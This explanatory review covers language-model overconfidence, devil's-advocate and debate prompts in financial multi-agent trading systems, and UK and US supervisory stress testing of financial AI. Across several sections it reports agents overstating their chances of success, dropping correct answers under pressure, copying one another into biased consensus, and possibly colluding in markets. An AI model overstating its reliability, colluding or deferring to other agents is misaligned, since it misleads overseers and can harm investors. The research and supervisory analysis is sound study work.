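A prompt that requires an objection every time sets both rates to 100%, so the chance of error stays at 20%. The objection may still be useful if it includes something the user can check, such as the latest inflation figure. Otherwise, it is better to let the model reply that it has no serious objection, or to ask for a revised probability.

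### What happens to confidence

Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models debate six policy motions over three rounds in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*. After each speech, the models privately stated their chance of winning. Only one side can win, so the two sides' estimates should average about 50%. In debates between different models, average confidence started at 72.9% and rose to 83.3%. When models debated copies of themselves, it rose from 64.1% to 75.2%.

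A self-criticism prompt told the models to consider why they would win and why their opponent could. Their confidence rose by only 3.05 points, from 67.0% to 70.1%. The prompt slowed the increase but left the models far too confident. Telling them that they had exactly a 50% chance of winning kept their confidence lower, although it rose by more, 7.1 points, from 50% to 57.1%. The equivalent for a financial forecast would be to state how often similar events have happened, which is difficult if there are none.

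These figures measure confidence in winning a debate, not confidence in being right. *CRAwDAD* (2025), a study of two models debating questions about cause and effect, reports a similar pattern for confidence in answers. Models defending an answer expressed no uncertainty after criticism, and models persuaded to switch often became more confident in the new answer. However, the researchers had instructed the models to be confident.

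Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) compared agents' confidence with known outcomes in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. They had coding agents attempt 100 software tasks, then asked other agents, built on the same models, how likely each patch was to work. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73%, but only 35% of the patches worked. In a second version, the reviewing agent had to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

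This reduced calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the success rate, from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. It also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

Calibration can improve even if the agent gets no better at recognising bad patches. If an agent answered 35% for every patch, its estimates would be well calibrated on average but useless for choosing between patches. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far confidence fell on working and failing patches. The ranking score is the chance that a working patch gets a higher estimate than a failing one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

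| Reviewing model | Fall in confidence, working patches | Fall in confidence, failing patches | Ranking score, ordinary review | Ranking score, bug search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Looking for bugs lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence about equally on passing and failing patches. A simple statistical correction of its ordinary estimates reduced calibration error much further, to 0.01. For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell more on failing patches, as it should if the critique is useful, but with only 100 tasks the difference was not statistically significant.

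The statistical correction requires a record of past successes and failures, which nobody has for a new kind of crisis. A devil's-advocate prompt can be used without one, so it could help a model that is known to be overconfident even if it only lowers confidence uniformly. The user would still have to guess how large the reduction should be.

Overconfidence persists in more recent work. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model chose 87 open mathematical conjectures, estimated its chance of solving each at 62% on average, and solved nine (about 10%). Its estimates were still useful for ranking the conjectures, with a score of 0.71.

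It may be better to ask for objections before the model has produced an answer. In the coding study, agents that saw only the task ranked the outcomes slightly better than ordinary reviewers who also saw the patch. This held for all three models, although none of the differences was significant on its own. In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) stopped two models partway through their reasoning and asked for the answer. Reasoning in which the model had settled on its answer early contained 2.8 times as many flaws on common-sense questions, but only 1.1 to 1.3 times as many on three harder sets of questions. Neither study tested whether a devil's-advocate prompt works better before the answer than after it, but a risk manager could easily ask how bonds might fall before asking for the portfolio's loss.

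### Premortems on real forecasts

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on 100 questions about politics, economics, the weather and other subjects. The questions resolved in December 2024, after the training cutoffs of the four models in the main study. Compared with a plain request for a probability, a premortem improved the Brier score by 0.008, self-critique by 0.004 and a simulated debate by 0.003. None of these gains was statistically significant, and the premortem's margin of error was about 0.011.

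The self-critique and premortem prompts made the forecasts less cautious. The forecasts were on average 16.5 percentage points away from 50% with self-critique and 15.4 with the premortem, compared with 13.4 for the plain prompt. A prompt that had the model propose answers, evaluate them and select one significantly worsened the Brier score, by 0.033.

These results suggest that a premortem has at most a small effect on ordinary forecasts. The models are now old, and a newer one might use the same instruction better. The questions also covered a single month without a financial crisis, so the results are weak evidence about cases where the usual assumptions fail.

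### When doubt spoils a correct answer

Challenging a model can also make it abandon a right answer. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked small models multiple-choice questions and then told them, without giving a reason, that the answer seemed wrong. Qwen3-4B abandoned 13.6% of its right answers and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones. If a is the initial accuracy, k the share of right answers abandoned and c the share of wrong answers corrected, accuracy changes by

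(1 − a) × c − a × k,

which is positive only when a is below c / (c + k). For Qwen3-4B the limit was 76%. Its initial accuracy was 66%, so the challenge raised it by 5.7 points.

A changed answer can serve as the objection in the earlier calculation. With rates of 43.2% and 13.6%, it would raise a 20% chance of error to 44%. The change is therefore moderately informative, even though the challenge contained no information.

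Having space to reason made a large difference. When Qwen3-4B had to reply to the challenge in at most 96 tokens, it corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers, and its accuracy fell slightly. A devil's-advocate prompt that demands a one-line verdict would probably be much less useful too.

The rates also depend on how hard the questions are. On an easier set, where Qwen3-4B started at 86% accuracy, it changed only 3.6% of its right answers, and its accuracy rose 3.9 points. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) found a similar trade-off on medium-difficulty questions that required combining several facts. Asking the model to reflect helped when most of its sampled answers were wrong, but often hurt when at least half were right.

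A model's first answer is more likely to be wrong on unfamiliar events, which may be a reason to save the devil's advocate for them. But the correction rate could also be lower on these events, because the model may identify weaknesses in its answer without producing a better one.

Telling a model to doubt itself adds little to a direct instruction to check. *DoubtBench* (Ahuja, Dwivedi and Kurmi, 2026) tested six small models on 6,400 tasks with exact answers. Adding self-doubt to an instruction to check changed accuracy by between −1.4 and +2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. A prompt about the 60/40 portfolio should therefore specify what to check, such as the direction of bond prices, and need not tell the model to feel uncertain.

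Asking a model for a confidence score can make it easier to persuade. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, used repeated false arguments to try to make six models abandon correct answers. Requesting a confidence score with each answer made the models easier to persuade in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset. For GPT-4o-mini, the share of cases that withstood persuasion fell by 18.7 percentage points on average, while two other small models mostly became more resistant. The arguments came from a persuader, so the study did not test devil's-advocate prompts. The results are still a reason to record the original forecast before the criticism begins and to require a specific reason for any change.

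### When the critic has read the same books

The method is limited mainly because the critic and the forecaster often share their training data. The critic can bring up events in that data that the forecaster left out, such as those of the 1970s. But an instruction to disagree supplies no new facts, so if the data contain nothing about a new mechanism, the critic may miss it too. It might still infer the mechanism from familiar parts.

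The objection formula shows how this could mislead a bank. Suppose a forecast has a 20% chance of being wrong, and a critic normally objects to 80% of wrong forecasts and 10% of right ones. In a new kind of crisis, the critic misses the same errors as the forecaster and objects to only 10% of forecasts, whether right or wrong. The chance of error then stays at 20% whether or not the critic objects. A risk manager who relies on the critic's record in ordinary times would take the lack of an objection to mean that the chance of error is about 5%.

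Reviewing in a separate conversation may help with a different problem, a model's failure to notice its own mistakes. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites tests of 14 open models that found an average "blind spot" of 64.5%, a measure of how often models fail to correct errors in their own output that they do correct when the same errors come from outside. However, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found only a small and statistically insignificant benefit from reviewing in a fresh session.

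Song also tested whether adding a different model as a reviewer catches more errors, using 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. Song could not fully verify the records of Claude's reviews.

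Other evidence suggests that different models share many errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecast errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 Metaculus questions, and suggested overlapping training data as one cause. But this figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because each error is a forecast minus the same outcome. If two forecasters' probabilities are unrelated to each other and to the outcome, their errors still have a correlation of

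u / (u + v),

where u is the variance of the outcomes and v the variance of each set of forecasts. If 40% of the answers are "yes" and the forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.25, this gives 0.24 / 0.3025, or 0.79.

Multiple-choice tests avoid this problem because models can choose different wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined questions with three wrong options. When two models both erred, they would pick the same wrong option a third of the time by chance, but according to Song's summary, they did so about 60% of the time. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, so the best available model may be a less independent critic.

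The pattern extends to numerical estimates. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), errors in single estimates from different small models correlated at 0.37 to 0.60 across four datasets, compared with 0.73 to 0.91 for two estimates from the same model. A second model would therefore provide a partly independent check on an estimate of how far bonds might fall.

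Looking for faults can reduce this agreement. In the coding study, when the three models predicted whether a task would succeed before seeing a patch, they agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared verdicts were right. After searching the patches for bugs, they agreed in 44% of cases, and 38% of those verdicts were right. Part of the improvement came from predicting failure more often on tasks that mostly failed. The agents could also inspect the code, whereas a critic of a crisis forecast may have no equivalent evidence. Current prices, confidential information about who has borrowed what, or a person with market experience could provide some.

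### No direct test on an unprecedented market event

No published experiment appears to have tested devil's-advocate prompts on an unprecedented market event. The closest evidence comes from Wang and Saxena's trading experiment, in which a cautious prompt did not prevent most of the selling after bad news. But that prompt did not include a request for arguments against selling, and the news was of a familiar kind.

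A direct test would ask models to forecast the same events, all from after their training cutoff, using three prompts: a plain request for a forecast, a request to forecast and then check the answer, and a devil's-advocate prompt. The second prompt is necessary because any gain from the devil's-advocate prompt could come from the extra reasoning alone.

The test would also need calm periods. Suppose a prompt raises the stated chance of a crash from 10% to 30% every time. If all 20 events in the test are crashes, the Brier score improves from 0.81 to 0.49. If only one of the 20 is a crash, the score worsens from 0.05 to 0.11.

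## Sceptics and debates in financial agent systems

Several research groups have made a critic a permanent part of their investment systems. In these systems, several agents study a company or an economy from different angles before the system decides. The agents are usually the same language model running under different instructions. A critic's usefulness depends first on which parts of the decision it can change.

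### What the critic may change

*FinDebate* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives its sceptic the least power. Five analyst agents read a company's earnings call and draft a report that recommends betting on a rise or a fall in the share price over the next day, week and month. Three more agents then revise the draft once. One adds supporting evidence, the sceptic adds risks and ways to hedge them, and a leader writes the final version. The sceptic's prompt forbids it to change any recommendation or the stated conviction, which the report template fixes at 70% to 80% whatever the call contains. If the revision alters the core of the report, the system returns the original draft.

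The restriction exists because long reports tend to drift when agents rewrite them repeatedly, but it also means that a wrong recommendation always stays in the report. Cai and colleagues had GPT-4o score reports produced with and without the debate on qualities such as readability, coherence and factual accuracy. The debate raised the average score by 0.17 to 0.29 on a four-point scale, depending on the model. GPT-4o did not score whether the share price moved as predicted, and the debate could not have improved that result.

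The debate can still affect investors, because the leader's prompt asks for the most persuasive report possible. Suppose the revision convinces 20 more readers to follow the recommendations, and only 40% of the recommendations are right in a crisis. Twelve of those readers would follow a wrong one.

*TradingAgents* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a bullish researcher argues for an investment and a bearish one argues against it. After a set number of rounds, a facilitator picks the stronger case, so the bearish researcher can win. A trader agent then proposes a trade, three agents with different appetites for risk debate it, and a fund manager makes the final decision.

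*AlphaAgents* (Zhao, Garber and colleagues, 2025), a system from the asset manager BlackRock, requires its agents to agree instead. One agent reads company accounts, one reads news and one studies prices. Each speaks at least twice, and the discussion continues until all three agree to buy or sell. Any agent can change the result, but the discussion can't end while one still disagrees. In one example, the agents weighed a cybersecurity company's market leadership against sales of shares by insiders and ended with a "unanimous" recommendation to sell. Readers have to check the discussion log to see the earlier doubts.

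*FinCom* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule called Disagree-or-Commit. Research, quantitative and risk agents answer in turn, and each must either correct a flaw in the earlier reasoning or endorse it and add a new fact. A supervisor then writes the final answer. Because the rule allows agents to agree, it avoids the problem of a critic that objects every time.

### Do the systems work better with dissent?

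TradingAgents' published results do not show whether the debate between its agents produced its gains. Xiao and colleagues tested the system from January to March 2024 and reported a 26.6% gain from trading Apple shares, which fell 5.2% over the period. The Sharpe ratio of 8.2 was so high that they rechecked the calculations, and they attributed it to a period with few setbacks. The reported annual return of 30.5% is also odd, since a gain of 26.6% in three months amounts to more than 150% a year. They compared the system with buying and holding and with four simple trading rules, so the gain could have come from the news, the choice of models or the 60 technical indicators as easily as from the debate.

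AlphaAgents has a closer comparison, but it does not separate the effect of discussion from the effect of having more data. Zhao and colleagues picked from 15 technology shares and followed the resulting portfolios for four months from February 2024. With instructions for a risk-neutral investor, the group's portfolio beat those of the accounts agent and the price agent. But each single agent saw only one kind of data, while the group had all three, so a vote without discussion might have done just as well. With cautious instructions, every agent portfolio trailed the full set of shares, because technology shares rose strongly.

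Yang and colleagues tested FinCom with and without its rule. On risk-management tasks, the committee scored 59.3% without the rule and 90.5% with it. A single language model without tools scored 73.3%, so part of the gain only made up for the loss from using a committee. On 50 questions from an outside benchmark, the score fell from 66.0% to 58.7%, a difference within the margin of error.

The large gain on risk tasks calls for some caution. There were 30 of these tasks, but the two scores match 16 correct out of 27 and 19 out of 21, so some answers may be missing. If all the missing answers were wrong, the rule's advantage would shrink to 19 correct out of 30, compared with 16 without it. The developers also wrote the tasks, and answers counted as correct if they contained the expected information, so the scores don't measure forecast accuracy.

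### Debate against a simple average

Averaging several independent answers is much cheaper than a debate, and it already reduces error. Suppose that bonds lose 15% in an inflation shock, after one agent predicted a 5% gain and another predicted the 15% loss. Their average is a 5% loss. For squared errors,

error of the average = average error of the agents − spread of their forecasts,

where the spread is the average squared distance from the mean forecast. Here 100 = 200 − 100. If a debate persuades the first agent, the error disappears. If the second agent gives way, the error rises to 400. If they meet halfway, the group still predicts a 5% loss and the debate has added nothing.

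In *Macro Economists in the Machine*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026) found something close to the halfway case. They gave two GPT-4o mini agents the same seven economic indicators, including inflation expectations, unemployment and the strength of the dollar. The "hawkish" agent put more weight on inflation and high interest rates, and the "dovish" one on jobs and growth. Each week, both agents rated 15 funds, most of which track commodities, from −2 to +2. If their ratings differed by more than 0.15 on average, they reviewed each other's ratings for up to two rounds. The debate portfolio then used the average of the two agents' ratings.

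Every strategy passed its ratings through the same portfolio formula, which multiplied a fund's normal weight by

1 + 0.25 × rating,

before applying common limits on risk and trading. The design therefore isolates how each agent interpreted the economy. The test covered 124 weeks from October 2023 to February 2026.

| Strategy | Annual return | Sharpe ratio | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkish agent | 7.74% | 0.57 | 9.37% |
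| Dovish agent | 7.61% | 0.56 | 9.48% |
| Debate between them | 7.69% | 0.57 | 9.40% |
| Fixed rule, no language model | 7.11% | 0.53 | 9.15% |
| No economic signal | 6.68% | 0.52 | 9.54% |

The debate portfolio's Sharpe ratio was only 0.001 above the average of the two agents' ratios. Wang and colleagues conclude that debate protects an investor from picking the wrong viewpoint, which is useful when nobody knows which viewpoint will suit the next year. A portfolio built from the average of the agents' first ratings would probably give the same protection, and comparing the two portfolios would have tested whether the discussion itself helped.

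Averaging also discards information. If one agent rates gold +1 and the other −1, the average is 0, and the portfolio is the same as if both had been neutral. Yet the agents disagreed most around turning points in the economy, when an investor would most want a warning. A system could instead report the disagreement or take less risk as it grows.

### Smaller falls from holding more cash

Huang, Alrassan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading*, come closest to removing the debate while keeping everything else the same. Agents running on GPT-5 mini built share portfolios for 35 quarter-long scenarios between late 2021 and September 2025. One agent focused on company value, one on risk and one on price patterns. In one version, the system averaged their independent portfolios. In another, the agents criticised each other and revised once before a judge chose the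 final portfolio. A third version also checked whether each revision followed from the agent's stated reasoning.

The last column of the table shows how far the first portfolio would have fallen if it had held as much cash as the others.

| Version | Return per quarter | Cash | Average largest fall | Fall expected from cash alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of three agents | 4.63% | 7.5% | 9.33% | 9.33% |
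| Debate | 4.47% | 12.6% | 8.88% | 8.81% |
| Debate with check | 4.31% | 13.8% | 8.64% | 8.70% |

The extra cash the agents held can account for almost all of the reduction in losses. Debate made them more cautious, but there is little sign that it helped them choose safer shares. An investor who wants that caution could get it from a simple instruction to hold cash. Across 455 runs of several versions of the debate, the resulting portfolios beat an equal-weighted portfolio of the available shares only 33% of the time.

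Better arguments didn't lead to better returns either. More detailed prompts raised a GPT-5 judge's score for reasoning from 0.72 to 0.84, partly because the agents considered more alternatives. Across 210 runs, the correlation between that score and returns was 0.03. But the scores in those runs were fairly similar, which makes any link hard to detect.

Risk controls have had mixed effects elsewhere. *TradingGroup* (2025) reports that adding them to a stripped-down trading system cut its return on Tesla by 77% but made the portfolio steadier. Removing only the risk-management module from the full system raised the return on Netflix and lowered it on the other four datasets. The value of risk controls therefore depends on the stock and on the rest of the system. These controls also did not argue a case, as a critic would.

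### How agents come to agree

A debate loses the benefit of averaging if the agents copy one another. In a five-round debate among four agents, Huang and colleagues found that the agents' planned cash holdings ranged from 10% to 50% at the start and from 55% to 61% at the end. The plans lost the most variety at the first revision. Prompts that urged the agents to stay independent had little effect.

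A hard limit worked better in one set-up, where the Sharpe ratio rose from 0.50 to 0.64 when two agents could change their portfolios by at most 10% during a revision. The gain was statistically significant on its own, but the researchers tested several interventions and measures, which makes a chance finding more likely. The gain also almost disappeared when they added a third agent. *ContestTrade* (2025) instead makes research agents compete. Removing that contest cut the system's return from 52.8% to 32.8%, though the paper calls for more test periods and repeated runs.

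Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, studied how agents converge on investment advice. Ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents each proposed how to invest $10,000 in five assets, then saw the others' proposals and revised their own. The debate lasted seven rounds, and Okawa repeated it with 50 random seeds. Okawa measured bias as the share of the money in US assets, or in technology.

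The result depended on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. At a low temperature, a modest initial lean towards the US became a shared position within one or two rounds. At higher temperatures, the agents were less likely to lock in the initial lean. Okawa explains this with a model from physics. For a choice between two options, a simplified version is

m(next round) = tanh(K × m + b),

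where m runs from −1 (all choose one option) to +1 (all choose the other), b is each agent's own lean, and K is the pull of the group divided by the temperature. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1.

Suppose 55% of agents initially prefer US shares, so m = 0.1, and the agents' own lean, b, is also 0.1. If K, the strength with which they follow each other, is 0.5, the proportion preferring US shares settles at about 60%. If K is 2, it rises from 55% to 65%, 80%, 93% and 97% in four rounds. The difference comes entirely from K, because the agents' own lean is the same in both cases.

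Mixing agents with slightly different temperatures reduced the bias in the investment task and improved returns. On simpler two-choice tasks, the agents agreed less strongly when each saw fewer of the others' answers, or when the group mixed models from three companies. But a high temperature also makes individual advice more erratic.

The consensus was not clearly a mistake. US companies make up more than half of the world's stock market by value, so a portfolio with a large US share is not necessarily unbalanced. Okawa measured returns over only five weeks, from 7 December 2025 to 12 January 2026, and all 50 seeds covered that same period. The prompt also told the agents to improve their portfolios "based on others' opinions", so some of the conformity came from following instructions. A critic told to defend its view might keep it longer.

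### Training cutoffs and crisis periods

A model's memory of past prices can inflate the results of a debate, as it can in any other backtest. The source cited earlier puts GPT-4o's cutoff at October 2023, while *Toward Expert Investment Teams* (Miyazaki, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) puts it at August 2023. The AlphaAgents test came after both dates.

| Study | Test period | After the models' cutoffs? | Comparison without debate |
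|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Earnings calls, mostly from a dataset published in 2022 | Mostly not | Yes, for report quality |
| Xiao and colleagues | January–March 2024 | Yes | None |
| Zhao and colleagues | February–May 2024 | Yes | Single agents with less data |
| Wang and colleagues | October 2023–February 2026 | Almost entirely | Single agents |
| Huang and colleagues | Late 2021–September 2025 | Mostly not | Average of independent agents |
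| Okawa | December 2025–January 2026 | Yes | First round of the debate |

The best comparison is therefore also among the most exposed to the model's memory of past market results. This matters less than it would for a single trading agent, because the versions with and without debate use the same model and so have the same memory. But an agent that has memorised which shares did well in 2022 could lose that advantage if other agents persuade it to change its choice, which would make debate look worse than it is.

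Few results cover crises. In the first quarter of 2022, when inflation was surging, a portfolio from one of Huang and colleagues' three-agent debates gained 2.8% while the S&P 500 lost 5.2%. In two quarters when the index rose, portfolios from the same kind of debate trailed it by 5.1 and 2.8 percentage points. One would expect this pattern from cautious portfolios.

Caution did not help in a worse quarter, when the S&P 500 lost 16.4% and a debate among GPT-5 mini agents lost 19.4%. (The paper also labels this scenario as the first quarter of 2022, but the index return suggests that the trading was in the second.) A debate in which Gemini 2.5 Flash played most of the roles produced the same portfolio, with equal amounts in every share. Huang and colleagues see this result as agents giving in to one another under stress. But equal holdings are also a sensible default when nobody knows what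 to buy, and independent agents might have chosen them without any debate. Either way, using a second company's model provided no diversification when the market fell most.

Wang and colleagues' debate did not help in its difficult period either. In late 2023, when interest rates were at their peak, its Sharpe ratio was −1.32, compared with −1.30 for the portfolio without economic signals. They report a single Sharpe ratio for their second period, January 2024 to February 2026, so the effect of the April 2025 tariff shock can't be isolated from it.

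### What a fair test would hold constant

The best argument for debate is that disagreement between agents shows a risk manager which assumptions to check. This can be useful even if debate does not improve the agents' own decisions, but none of these trading tests measured that benefit. The risk manager also has to see the disagreement, and an averaged rating or a forced consensus tends to hide it.

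These systems vary widely in the resources they use. Wang and colleagues' weekly ratings cost about $0.002 per date, while TradingAgents needed 11 model calls and more than 20 tool calls for each decision. Huang and colleagues' longer debates took 7 to 13 minutes and cost $5 to $8, which is reasonable for a quarterly portfolio but too slow for a crash like that of 6 May 2010.

To test whether debate helps, a researcher would give every version of the system the same models, data, tools and number of model calls. One version would average independent answers, one would let the agents debate, and one would add a critic that can reverse the decision. A fourth would place FinDebate's restrictions on the critic, to measure the effect of the power to reverse decisions. All the portfolios should carry the same market risk, so that the effect of holding more cash is not mistaken for better judgment.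 The researcher should also record each agent's first answer and count how often debate corrects or introduces errors.

Such a test would also need a lot of data. When Huang and colleagues compared two versions of the same two-agent debate, the difference in quarterly returns had a standard deviation of about 2.4 percentage points. With that much variation, a study would need about 47 independent quarters to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point advantage. Their 35 scenarios came from only 12 quarters, few of which were crises. Simulated markets could provide the missing cases. In them, a researcher could give the critic one fact that the other agents lack, such as how much the sellers have borrowed, and see whether the group acts on it or persuades the critic to change its mind.

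## Audits and supervisory stress tests of financial AI

A bank deciding whether to use a language model cannot wait for enough crises to test it on. Banks had the same problem with older statistical models, and they have three standard ways to test a model under conditions that have not yet occurred. Scenario analysis changes many conditions at once, sensitivity analysis changes one at a time, and reverse stress testing starts from a failure and works back to what could cause it.

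### Applying the three methods to a language model

In a scenario test, the tester gives the model the documents and data it would receive in an imagined crisis, in the order they would arrive, and records what it recommends at each stage. The tester must decide in advance what counts as a good response. For example, the model should detect when two price feeds disagree and should stay within the bank's trading limits.

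Asking about the 60/40 portfolio twice and changing only the cause of the fall in shares is a sensitivity test, as were the fake date tests. Such tests need few prompts, but they miss failures that appear only when several inputs change together. With ten inputs and three possible values for each, changing one input at a time takes 21 prompts, while covering every combination takes 59,049. Each prompt also needs repeated runs because the model's answers vary. If a model gives a dangerous answer 5% of the time, ten runs have a 60% chance of missing it.

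A reverse test of the 60/40 portfolio could start with the fund that had borrowed enough to hold twice its capital. Suppose its lenders will close it down if it loses 30% of that capital, which means a 15% loss on the portfolio. The fund fails when

0.6s + 0.4b = −15%.

The fund would not survive if shares fell by 25% while bonds stayed flat, or if shares fell by 20% and bonds by 7.5%. If the fund's language model always assumes that bonds will rise by 5%, its output will show the fund surviving any fall in shares smaller than 28.3%. The tester then looks for events that could push shares down by 20% and bonds by 7.5%, such as a surge in inflation, doubts about a government's ability to repay its debts, or forced sales by other funds that had borrowed to buy both assets.

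The tester describes each event to the model in plain words and asks whether the fund would survive. A model that recognises the danger from inflation but not from forced sales has a specific weakness, which the fund can fix or work around. The tester can also remove details one by one to see how much evidence the model needs before its answer changes. A trading agent might fail by selling everything in one order, and the tester would look for the smallest piece of news that makes it do so.

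### An audit at three levels

Most published scores for financial agents measure accuracy or returns. In *Standard Benchmarks Fail*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that such scores give an "illusion of reliability" and that auditors should look first at how an agent fails. They propose stress tests of the model, the workflow around it, and the wider system.

An asset manager that uses a language model to write its morning risk report could be audited at three levels. At the model level, an auditor would check whether the model invents figures. At the workflow level, the auditor might freeze a data feed so that the model receives yesterday's prices during a crash. Even if the model reasons perfectly, its report could then be useless unless something in the workflow detects the old prices. At the system level, the auditor would examine what happens if many firms receive similar reports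 and all sell the same shares.

Chen and colleagues audited six agents, running on both commercial and open models, on three high-impact tasks and found weaknesses that the usual benchmarks had missed. An audit this small can show that weaknesses exist but not how common they are, and the agents date from early 2025. The vulnerabilities they emphasise (invented facts, stale data and manipulated prompts) are familiar ones that occur on ordinary days. They still matter in a crisis, because a price that is ten minutes old does far more harm in a crash than in a quiet market.

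### From one firm's risk to everyone's

Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity, examine how a fault in one firm's model can become a danger to the whole financial system. They start with the formula that banks use for the expected loss on a loan, which multiplies the probability of default, the share of the loan that the bank would lose, and the amount owed. Their version for an AI agent is

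expected harm = chance of a harmful action × severity × blast radius,

where the blast radius is how much the action can affect.

Suppose an agent controls $200 million and has a 0.1% chance each day of a fault that loses 5% of it. The expected loss is $10,000 a day. If 100 firms each run such an agent, the expected total is $1 million a day, whether or not the faults are connected. If the faults are independent, three or more firms each lose $10 million on the same day only about once in 26 years. But if a fault in a shared model hits all the firms at once, they lose a total of $1 billion about once every four years. A supervisor who examined each firm separately would calculate the same expected loss of $10,000 a day per firm in both cases.

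Connections between agents can add to this risk. Nagaraj and Lee show that agents that defer to each other more under stress can fail together even without a shared fault. In their analysis of cyberattacks, firms left to themselves also spend too little on prevention because other firms receive part of the benefit.

They prove that no amount of monitoring can substitute for prevention when the harm is irreversible, and conclude that regulators should limit shared dependence on any single underlying model before problems occur. The proof assumes that a review cannot intercept the irreversible action, which fits a payment that nobody can recall better than a market crash. In the simulated crashes described earlier, the selling took several minutes, and a freeze on new orders prevented most of the damage. It is still unclear how much of the risk in real markets is irreversible in their sense.

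### The British recommendation and the replies

In January 2026, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee called for AI-specific stress tests. According to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026), the committee wanted the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to help firms prepare for market shocks triggered by automated systems. It also criticised the authorities for a "wait and see" approach. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, had told the inquiry that an AI-specific market stress test would be valuable, according to Claims Journal's *UK Lawmakers Call for AI Stress Tests on Banks as Risks Mount* (2026).

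The Treasury held that existing rules already require firms to manage the risks of technology, including AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). When a member of the House of Lords asked about AI stress tests, the minister replied that the Treasury works closely with regulators to monitor evolving risks, according to Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services* (2026). The FCA repeated its view that rigid AI-specific rules might not keep pace with the technology, according to The Paypers' *FCA and Bank of England urged to adopt AI stress tests*.

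The Bank gave the fullest answer. Its deputy governor for financial stability, Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, agreed that stress tests and scenario analysis are valuable and rejected the "wait and see" charge. She listed three pieces of work:

- scenarios for how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and financial markets, which will feed into the Bank's broader stress tests;
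- AI scenarios for tests of cyberattacks and operational failures;
- simulations, with foreign partners, of when trading agents might herd and make a crisis worse.

Only the simulations deal directly with the shock the Treasury Committee described. A scenario in which AI companies' shares collapse tests a bank's investments and loans, and the bank could run it without using any AI. A cyberattack scenario tests the bank's defences. Breeden did not commit the Bank of England to a separate test of how firms' own AI systems would behave in a market shock.

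The simulations became Project Logos, which the BIS launched in June with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project has language models manage portfolios in an artificial market. Its aims include finding what makes the agents act alike, examining whether they amplify stress, and exploring interventions that change their behaviour. The planned output is a proof-of-concept report, so the project is research into how to test agents, not a test that banks must pass.

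### What the Bank of England has said since

The Bank's public statements became more pointed during the year. In her June speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that existing regulatory frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that a person could not realistically approve every action an agent takes. She argued that authorities now have to ask whether the financial system can observe and contain the behaviour of models, as well as whether each firm uses them well. She raised the possibility of market-wide circuit breakers or "kill switches" for faulty AI models.

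In November, Hall warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Two weeks later, the Bank of England said in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them.

According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Financial Policy Committee still considers the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, but it wants safeguards to grow with the agents' authority. It also recognises that agents could speed up withdrawals and sales even if each one works as intended. In the October survey, 46% of respondents reported agents that can act within defined restrictions, and 22% reported agents with conditional autonomy.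 Only 2% give agents broad autonomy, but many more firms already let software take some actions.

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), also published in November, sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. According to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), the regulator is mainly concerned about agents that start to move money, arrange borrowing or make investments at speed, and firms must work out which of these activities need authorisation. These expectations affect who may offer an agent and who is responsible for it, which is a separate question from how thousands of agents would behave in a crash.

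### American guidance leaves out language models

In April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Much of it would suit a language model, including its recommendations to test a model before first use, monitor it as markets change, and look for assumptions or data that several models share. It also recommends "effective challenge" from independent experts with enough authority to change the model. The sceptic in FinDebate would not meet that standard because it is not allowed to alter any recommendation.

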